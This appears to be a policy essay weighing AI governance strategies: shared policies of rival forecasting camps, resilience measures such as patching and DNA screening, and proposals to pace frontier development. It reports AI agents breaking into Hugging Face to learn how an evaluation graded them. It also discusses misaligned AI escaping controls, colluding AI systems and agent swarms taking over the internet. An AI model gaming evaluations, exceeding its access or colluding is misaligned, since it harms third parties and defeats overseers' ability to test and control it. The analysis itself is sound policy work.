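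In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, one of the *AI 2027* authors, attended a two-day workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. With the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and others, they looked for strong disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find hardly any. Carlini then drafted a statement, and he, Larsen, Kapoor, Narayanan, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo revised it until it represented all their views. It came out that November as Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Of its eleven points of agreement, five are mostly forecasts and six concern what people should do:

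- Governments should build the expertise to track AI, help evaluate models (especially where national security is at stake) and organise defences that AI companies can't put in place themselves.
- Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine systems during and after training. Whistleblowers and outside researchers need stronger protection.
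- Alignment research deserves investment, but people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and develop controls that work even if alignment fails.
- Nobody should give today's AI systems autonomous control of things like nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and governments can help it along.
- Governments should watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI while the public knows nothing about it.

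The two camps still disagreed about what happens once AI can do AI research. *AI 2027* predicted that progress would then speed up dramatically. Kapoor and Narayanan thought systems would still have to learn from slow contact with the real world, and expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They also had more faith in controls on AI systems than the other camp, which thought such controls would fail against superhuman AI and that solving alignment was therefore essential.

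When people with opposite forecasts back the same policy, their shared support can't depend on either forecast. This is evidence that the policy is robust to timelines. It is weaker evidence that the policy works, since both sides could share a mistake. The evidence also comes from six people, none of whom holds the position that Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes to the Trump administration, that the industry should police itself. Rivals also agree more easily on measures that require little of anyone. When people agree on a course of action without agreeing on the reasons for it, legal scholars call this an "incompletely theorised agreement". Such an agreement lets work begin, but it can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has established how far it extends.

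Both camps predicted that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029. They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, from the *AI 2027* camp, only barely agreed, with median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. Their side abandoned the joint forecast within a year, and Lifland and Kokotajlo now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

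The other side has kept its general outlook but revised parts of it in response to intrusions by AI agents in 2026. In the most prominent one, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

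Both camps have therefore become more concerned, which does not seem to have weakened the case for the policies they share. But they now also want different things. Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development, and for them government expertise has become a small part of what is needed. Kapoor and Narayanan still see common ground with the safety community on many policies, and want companies to be liable for what their agents do and to meet standards for how they organise safety work.

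*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two prerequisites for benefiting from AI: conditions in which humans keep meaningful agency alongside it, and enough stability between rival powers to create those conditions. People in both camps could accept these aims and still disagree about a pause.

### What larger groups of experts have said

Two older surveys reached more people. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 replies. The think tank chose people it believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist viewpoint, which gives great weight to the far future. It asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce accident risk" but less specific than a particular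 project. Respondents could oppose a goal as well as support it, which makes the question well suited to choosing between policies. However, Rethink Priorities put the results in a separate folder with conditions on sharing them, and the replies date from before the wide public use of chatbots.

*New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports a 2023 poll in which 51 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society judged 50 safety and governance practices that companies building AGI might adopt. A majority supported all but one. According to the full paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, and submit their models to outside audits. Average support across the 50 practices was 85.2%.

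Support that broad doesn't help much in choosing between policies. Respondents could favour nearly everything because the survey asked whether companies should do each thing, not which to do first or what to give up for it. The survey was also about companies' conduct, and Clark was worried about turning such practices into law. He put mandatory testing on his list of likely regrets two years after almost all of these experts had endorsed testing as good practice.

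### Too little or too late

The most damaging objection is that these measures may not be enough if advanced AI comes soon, and the position's own supporters raise it. Clark asked whether his four no-regret actions would be enough if powerful systems arrived at the end of 2026 or in 2027, and answered "almost certainly not". Sarma and colleagues concede that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they discuss would not be ready in time, and most of their proposals for better forecasting "will not matter".

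In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that safety advocates, including his company, had concentrated on policies that keep options open, prepare for a fast reaction or give more insight into what is coming. His examples include transparency laws and data on AI's effects on jobs. "These are not enough," he says, but they had felt like all that was possible while most policymakers saw AI as a fairly ordinary technology. Knowledge-first policies may therefore be popular partly because they were the most that advocates could get.

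The invented scores show how much the objection matters. Suppose the government postpones strict measures until it knows more. It learns enough in time in the misuse and concentrated-power futures, where waiting scores 4 and 8, but too late in the misalignment future, where waiting scores 0. This leaves out evaluator capacity's own scores, which may already include some of the benefit of better decisions. If the probability of the misuse future is 20% and that of the misalignment future is $p$, waiting has an expected value of $7.2 - 8p$ and licensing at once has $13p - 2.4$. Waiting is better until $p$ passes $9.6/21$, or about 46%. Someone who puts the chance of short timelines at 65% would have to think misalignment is the main danger in about 70% of those cases before preferring to license at once.

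Sarma and colleagues reply that the possibility of advanced AI arriving early is a reason to act quickly. They advise governments to start immediately with whatever they can do fastest, and to replace annual assessments with something closer to continuous monitoring. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already do some of this work, and expanding them should be quicker than founding new bodies. But some tasks, such as recruiting experts and gaining access to companies' systems, will still take time. Sarma and colleagues also say that building forecasting infrastructure nobody turns out to need would be a much smaller mistake than neglecting it. This is the argument from unequal costs again, but it is fairly convincing here because the investment is cheap.

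A better reply is that stricter policies need the same experts. A licensing authority has to judge which models are dangerous, and a government that wants a pause has to check whether companies are obeying it. Expertise built this year would help with either, even if it achieved little alone. This is a reason to build capacity, but not to postpone everything else until it exists.

Even with more time, governments might not learn what they need to know. Both camps in Asterisk expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations fail to detect, so a government could test a model thoroughly and be wrongly reassured. Sarma and colleagues say the most useful warning of very fast progress is how far AI has automated AI research. The frontier companies are best placed to measure this, but competition may discourage any one of them from sharing its figures. Government experts will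 therefore depend on disclosure, either voluntary or required by law.

### Knowledge that nobody acts on

A government may also learn what it needs to know and do nothing. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests designed to stay difficult for years, and that no single milestone brought a dramatic change in policy. Companies can ignore knowledge too. More research would not have corrected the failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Kapoor and Narayanan judge that known methods of controlling AI agents would have prevented the break-in, and that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions.

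Defenders of the position can answer that evidence changes what is politically possible. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the incidents of 2026 became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and that the public reacted fiercely. Without outside experts to investigate, the next warning sign might go unnoticed or be mistaken for an ordinary software fault. A government can also decide in advance what it will do if certain evidence appears, which makes the evidence harder to ignore.

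How much this helps depends on who governs. In October 2026 Clark renewed his call for robust regulation of frontier AI. According to Deccan Chronicle, he said that President Trump opposed the idea of regulation but China did not. A president who opposes regulation in principle may stay opposed however good the government's measurements become, though a successor could still use the staff and data if advanced AI arrives late enough.

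## The case for strengthening society's defences

A hospital that keeps its software up to date is harder to hack, whether the attacker is a criminal gang, a hostile state or an AI agent that nobody controls. It can take this precaution without knowing which model an attacker will use or when transformative AI will arrive. People who put resilience first want governments to build many such defences. Resilience here means society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whichever AI system was involved.

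In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor centre their policy advice on resilience. They contrast it with "nonproliferation", their name for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build models and bans on open-weight models. These policies depend entirely on restricting access, so they stop protecting anybody if someone leaks a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one, while defences at the target of an attack still work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the restrictions to fail because the methods are widely known, the costs keep falling and criminals can ignore a licence requirement.

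The argument for layered defences depends on whether they fail independently and how capable the attacker is. Suppose an attack must get past three defences that fail independently, each of which stops half the attacks that reach it. One attack in eight succeeds, compared with one in five against a single defence that stops 80%. But if all three share a weakness, they may be little better than one. And if the attacker is so capable that each defence stops only 10% of attacks, 73% get through even when the defences are independent. Most of the dispute about resilience concerns these two conditions.

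### Four classes of measures

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four classes:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
- Building technical and institutional capacity, through research funding, transparency rules, expertise in government and international cooperation.
- Putting specific defences in place, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for software developers to use AI defensively.
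- Spreading AI and authority over it, through competition, open model releases and several regulators instead of one.

They call everything in their programme except spreading AI "no regret", and much of it also appears in their joint statement with the *AI 2027* authors. They admit that spreading AI could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they want governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course. But changing course may come too late for models that people have already downloaded.

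They raise a similar objection to drastic restrictions. Controlling a superintelligence might require giving a few institutions great power over AI. But if AI proves to be an ordinary technology, the main dangers come from people and companies using it for their own ends, and concentrating power makes those dangers worse. Fewer companies would compete, and only researchers at those companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. More products would also rely on the same few models, so one flaw could expose them all, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

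AI Futures Project's 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, calls part of this a straw man. The group says few if any safety advocates want to ban open-source AI while leaving large companies alone. Most real proposals restrict the companies themselves or rely on treaties between states, and the group thinks these would reduce both concentrated power and misalignment. This is a good answer for rules that bind the leading companies most tightly, but it is less convincing for licensing, since large companies can afford the paperwork and newcomers may not be able to.

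### Extraordinary government intervention

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of AI's slow economic effects but thinks its dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. In their view, each of three features makes an intervention more extraordinary: it restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. They want stronger justification for each added feature, but they don't rule such interventions out.

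Kapoor and Narayanan's main worry is that the restrictions would have to keep growing. Controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and they worked as well as they did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that frontier capabilities become widely available within a few months. To delay that, a government would need to control open-weight models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

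They acknowledge that not all the precedents support their case. After terrorists began using dynamite, the United States accepted much more surveillance by the FBI. They also regard some restrictions as modest, including export controls on chips and voluntary testing before release, and these could give defenders time to prepare. A delay of a few months is worth very little to a hospital replacing its computers, but it could be worth a great deal if AI were improving as fast as Lifland and colleagues expect.

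### Finding, fixing and installing

Software security is the best test of the argument, because both attackers and defenders already use AI. To protect a program, someone has to find the flaw, the developers have to write a patch to fix it, and everyone who runs the program has to install the patch. Until they do, an attacker who knows about the flaw can use it against them.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that machines have for years been better than people at finding some kinds of software flaws. Programs called fuzzers, for example, feed software unusual inputs until it fails. Although anyone could download fuzzers, they became mainly tools of defence, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The broader transition to the internet was rougher, and for a while teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites.

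AI has since made the first step much faster. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to find flaws in critical software. Anthropic also scans open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reports flaws to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

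The later steps have not kept up. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) has since published figures for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Remainder | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number left unpatched tripled. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports without outside review and expects some to be false alarms, which need no patch. Nobody had checked most of the 37,966 candidate flaws, and Anthropic says human checking is its bottleneck.

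*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a bleaker account. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, a separate record that Anthropic updates in occasional batches. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service, which sends reports without human review.

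The comparison between 217 fixes and nearly 38,000 findings is unfair, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) also finds that some of VulnCheck's criticism rests on misread figures, and notes that the ledger leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. But even on Anthropic's higher count, roughly seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch. More AI scanning will do little for these programs unless someone also pays for people, or reliable AI tools, to check and repair the code.

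Installing patches may be slower still. According to The Record, Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often lack the staff to defend themselves. They consider Glasswing and similar projects important but insufficient.

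### The attacks of autumn 2026

NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents probe a network by themselves. Security teams had originally built these frameworks to test their own defences. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) adds that one of them, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

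Two of the agency's findings support investing in resilience. The attackers relied on cheap open models or illegally resold access, so a ban on releasing new frontier models would not have deprived them of their tools. They also exploited only known weaknesses, and nearly all the attacks would have failed against an organisation that followed standard security practice.

But organisations have had that advice for years, and many have not followed it. AI makes this neglect more dangerous, because an agent can find a forgotten password or key in minutes and keep attacking at almost no expense. In the invented example, where one attack in eight gets past the three defences, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 74% chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders therefore need to notice the early attempts and respond. The current frameworks are easy to detect, though the NCSC warns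 that later ones may not be.

David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable. His view counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in their 2025 essay that automated flaw-finding tends to favour defenders. Their opposition to restricting such tools depended on defenders having this advantage, and their later essay accepts that AI may disrupt it for a time.

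The attacks also provide little evidence of how well ordinary precautions will work against the strongest models. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which the designers had planted no flaw. The NCSC now advises organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. Any organisation can start disconnecting systems immediately, but it can install a patch only once one exists.

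### DNA orders and disease surveillance

Biological attacks require more than information. As Kapoor and Narayanan note, an attacker also has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and master skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. AI may make the information easier to get, but governments can make the other steps harder without regulating AI.

One of these steps is buying DNA. Laboratories routinely order it from companies that make sequences to specification. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If there is a match, an expert decides whether the customer has a legitimate use for it, as a vaccine laboratory might, and the company can refuse the order. Screening works against anyone who needs to buy the DNA, including someone who learned everything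 from a library. It is much less useful if some suppliers don't screen, because customers can buy from them instead. Matching is also less reliable for sequences unlike any known threat.

DNA screening doesn't fit neatly into the contrast between resilience and nonproliferation, because it is a chokepoint. A legal duty to screen would also have two of the three features of an extraordinary intervention, since it would act before any harm and burden companies that had done nothing wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan still support better screening. Their best defence is probably the one they give for nuclear controls, that a physical product is easier to control than knowledge. But this means restricting access can be good policy when the chokepoint is hard to bypass and honest customers lose little.

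Disease surveillance helps when prevention has failed. Doctors and laboratories report unusual illnesses, and health agencies test sewage for viruses, which can reveal an outbreak before many patients seek help. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and officials offered young children an extra vaccine dose before doctors had seen any cases of paralysis there. Early warning matters because infections multiply. If cases double every four days, an outbreak found 12 days sooner is an eighth of the size.

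Disease surveillance would work the same way for a natural epidemic, a laboratory accident or the AI-generated virus in RAND's exercises. It is therefore worth having even if nobody ever uses AI to make a weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because the same defences work in either case. That seems too strong, because if AI enables more people to attempt an attack, defences that let through a small fraction of attacks will fail more often, and a government would need better ones.

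### Misaligned systems

Many of these defences also limit a misaligned AI system, if it has to use the same routes as a human attacker. A patched server is as hard for an escaped agent to enter as for a criminal, and a DNA synthesis company can refuse an order no matter who placed it. But a system inside the company that developed it may not need to break in, because its developers have already given it access to their code and computers.

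AI Futures Project compares the problem to facing Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, borrowing an analogy from the computer scientist James Mickens. A good password is enough against ordinary criminals but not against Mossad, so spy agencies also try to make sure their staff aren't working for the enemy. For AI, the equivalent is alignment. AI Futures Project accepts that controls on AI systems can give people time to find better solutions, but only while the systems remain close to human ability. Defenders will also rely on AI themselves, and if their systems are misaligned too, the two sides' systems might make a deal with each other. In the invented example, this would mean that the defences are weaker and no longer fail independently.

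Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. A new medicine, for example, still needs trials on patients. They also expect organisations to hand over important decisions only after a system has proved reliable in less important ones. On this view, a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory.

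The argument about outside limits is fairly strong for medicine and manufacturing, but weaker for hacking and AI research, where a system can do most of the work on computers. The argument about careful adoption has held up less well, as Kapoor and Narayanan partly conceded after the intrusions of 2026. AI Futures Project had already replied that the least cautious adopters determine the pace of adoption, and cited the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update.

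They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. AI Futures Project responds by comparing it to the first weeks of Covid-19, when predicting a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions, but waiting for proof meant preparing too late. The asteroid comparison gives a good reason to fund research, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk in the meantime, especially if AI may improve faster than the research.

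The AI researcher David Krueger objects in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. This is true of defences that do nothing about extinction, but others could make extinction less likely. If a misaligned AI system tried to start a pandemic, disease surveillance might be among the few things that helped.

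### Concentrated power

Software patches and sewage tests do very little about a company or government that gains too much power lawfully. Patching may add to an AI company's power if thousands of software projects come to depend on its scanner. This is a serious gap, because Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that if AI is an ordinary technology, inequality, surveillance and concentrated power matter far more than catastrophic risks.

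Their programme deals with these dangers by protecting democratic institutions and spreading AI more widely. Much of the first part consists of aims rather than policies, though they do suggest stronger safety nets and a tax on AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. They admit that spreading AI could backfire, and AI Futures Project doubts that it would make governments better at responding to emergencies. The group suggests that, after a terrorist attack, officials would find it easier to tighten sanctions with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

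Resilience might also reduce structural risk by making it less important to win the race. Researchers at RAND argue that a country or company that develops advanced AI later, but manages its risks better, could overtake a leader that suffers serious disruption. If governments believed this, they would have less reason to cut corners. The argument assumes that the early leader does not gain a decisive and permanent advantage, but many people in the race expect that it will.

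### Can society build defences in time?

Critics also argue that defences take longer to build than short timelines allow. The *AI 2027* team has hinted at this more than argued it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote a critique of the team's scenario. In a comment on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, team member Daniel Kokotajlo challenged him to say which defensive technologies people could start on today and how they would gain momentum early in the scenario. In July 2026 the team proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready, as Axios' *First look* (2026) put it.

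The patching figures partly support the objection. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues predict, software maintainers will have about a year to clear a backlog that tripled in under six months. A country could start screening DNA orders in that time, but would struggle to build good disease surveillance from nothing.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that if restrictions gain only a few months, governments should use them to build defences. In their newsletter they add that AI causes harm when people deploy it, so society has many chances to intervene after a new ability appears. The first point holds even if timelines are short, and it suggests that restrictions and defences depend on each other. Glasswing is an example, since Anthropic gave a powerful model to selected defenders. The second point is less reassuring, because the 2026 intrusions began while companies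 were still testing their agents. The objection is much weaker if timelines are long, since defenders would have a decade or more to repair old software and train staff, although attackers' tools would keep getting cheaper.

Politics may explain the slow start as much as technology does. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government has been poor at these, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support. But when defences are spread across society, no single official can block them all. A hospital can take an old server off the internet without waiting for Congress, and a DNA company can screen its orders before any law requires it.

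## The case for limiting the pace of frontier development now

If the most capable AI systems arrived later, software maintainers could clear more of their backlog and governments could train more testers. Supporters of pacing want to create that delay deliberately, with proposals ranging from a two-week wait before a company uses a new model in its own research to an international slowdown lasting many years.

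### Unequal costs

The usual argument for pacing is that acting too late may cause irreversible harm, whereas acting too early costs money and causes delay. This is a stronger form of the argument for preparing early, and the same objections to badly designed rules apply. Sarma and colleagues accept this reasoning when it comes to safety and security policies, which they think should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. But they warn that hasty rules could cripple defensive uses of today's AI, or hold back open-source developers and so leave power with a few companies.

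Pacing fits this argument less well than testing does. If advanced AI turns out to be decades away, a government that hired evaluators too early can still use them, but one that slowed the industry may have delayed it for no benefit. The case for pacing therefore depends on showing that failing to slow development when necessary would be far worse than slowing it unnecessarily.

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation. She argues that even botched rules would mostly slow AI down by accident, and that this is the milder mistake. She compares people who worry that a halt would become permanent to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She thinks a society that stopped AI development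 would be unlikely to leave it stopped for very long.

A pause is worthwhile if $\Delta L > D$, where $\Delta$ is how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe, $L$ is the harm a catastrophe would do, and $D$ is the harm from delay. If a catastrophe would be a thousand times worse than a year's delay, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a tenth of a percentage point. But a pause might also raise the probability of some other irreversible outcome, such as an authoritarian state building superintelligence first. If that outcome would be about as bad as the catastrophe, the case for a pause depends on which probability changes more. Most of the disagreement about pacing is about those two probabilities.

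### What the 2026 proposals would do

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but does not call for the slowdown itself. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed it, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want society to have the option of buying time.

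A week later the AI Futures Project suggested what those tools might be. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four options for the United States:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else. Auditors may struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company would then gain little by hiding capability research there.
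- A limit on the models that companies may use to automate AI research. They might have to use models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A ceiling on risk, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by independent assessors.

The group sees the pause as a stopgap that the government could impose with almost no preparation. It likes the risk ceiling best in principle, because a company could move faster if it found safer methods. But risk assessment is subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could do a lot of damage with such a ceiling. The suggested ceiling of 1% a month is also looser than it may sound, since it comes to about 11% over a year, as the economist Li Gan calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

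Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came to support pacing in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, agreeing on limits among democratic countries, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

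On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned part of this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants risk assessments, mandatory testing and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop later models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. He also wants capability thresholds that would block the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security had not kept up with its capabilities.

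Anthropic is starting with its own 14-day wait, during which safety and security teams can use the new model. The wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). According to Parekh's *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, and has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

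### Where Amodei and the AI Futures Project part

The AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland backs the risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models. He also supports the waiting period but wants a longer one.

Amodei and Lifland disagree most about pausing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to reach an international agreement.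 Under his proposal, companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, they should go as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

They also differ on whether the United States needs a deal with China. Amodei would like one, but Lifland reads him as thinking, though he doesn't say so outright, that American action alone could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely with high confidence, far longer than America's lead. A smaller dispute is over what to limit. Lifland would cap the compute that companies use for AI research, because he doesn't think thresholds tied to a model's safety are the right method at present.

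They disagree about China mainly because they disagree about how much time safety requires. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. In September he thought "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, but a delay that long would usually use up the whole lead or more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that there are other ways to hold China back, and that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland and colleagues add that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. These arguments could answer the concern about China for a delay of several months, but they are less convincing for two years and much weaker for the many years that Lifland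 wants.

The waiting period would delay advanced AI by much less than a year. Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He makes assumptions that favor the policy: the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing a single training run by six weeks adds only two or three days of delay in his group's forecasting model, though he suspects this is a slight underestimate. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working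 with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement adds little confidence.

The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei does describe the 14 days as a small first step and an experiment. The experiment may be useful mainly as practice, since a company that has never held back a finished model from its own researchers doesn't know what doing so involves.

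### A map of three strategies

Three governance researchers compared three strategies for Western governments to work out when a moratorium would be better than the alternatives. They considered how soon advanced AI might arrive and how hard it might be to align.

| Strategy | When the map favours it | What it can turn into later |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development: national and international rules that give trustworthy developers the advantage | Long timelines, or easier alignment if timelines are not very short | Either of the others |
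| Strategic advantage: the United States or an alliance takes charge of AI development and races to stay ahead | Timelines under about five years, with easy or moderately hard alignment | Neither, except with great difficulty |
| Global moratorium: an international halt above some level of capability | Very hard alignment, unless timelines are long, or arrival as early as 2027 | Cooperative development, but probably not strategic advantage |

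If there are 20 years or more to work on the problem, the map favours cooperative development no matter how hard alignment is. With very short timelines, a moratorium can be the best choice even if alignment is fairly easy, because society also needs time to deal with misuse and conflict between states.

The last column is the most useful for a government that doesn't know when advanced AI will arrive. Governments can gradually tighten cooperative rules into a moratorium. A government that starts by racing makes its rivals race harder, and will then find it difficult to win their trust.

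The researchers drew the boundaries between the strategies using their own judgement, informed by the literature and conversations with experts, rather than data or a model. They assume that all three strategies are possible, though they think a moratorium would be the hardest to bring about. They also assume that the reader starts out indifferent between the three, which they admit is unrealistic. Someone who accepts the November forecasts is in the part of the map where cooperative development does worst, and must choose between a race and a moratorium largely by guessing how hard alignment is.

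### Moving compute into safety research

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a more limited measure. If a company has to do more safety research, it can take the compute from serving customers or from research that makes its models more capable. Gan compares these options over an 18-month "takeoff", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. At full speed, the company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

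The danger at any moment is

$$\lambda = [h(F) + k(F)\dot{F}]\,e^{-S}$$

where $F$ is the capability of the company's best model, $\dot{F}$ is how fast it is rising, and $S$ is the safety knowledge gained so far. The term $h(F)$ is the danger from having a model of that capability around for another month, and $k(F)$ is the danger from each step up in capability. Slower progress means more months at each level, which adds to the monthly danger. It also gives $S$ more time to grow, which shrinks both kinds. Adding up $\lambda$ over the whole takeoff gives a total $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$.

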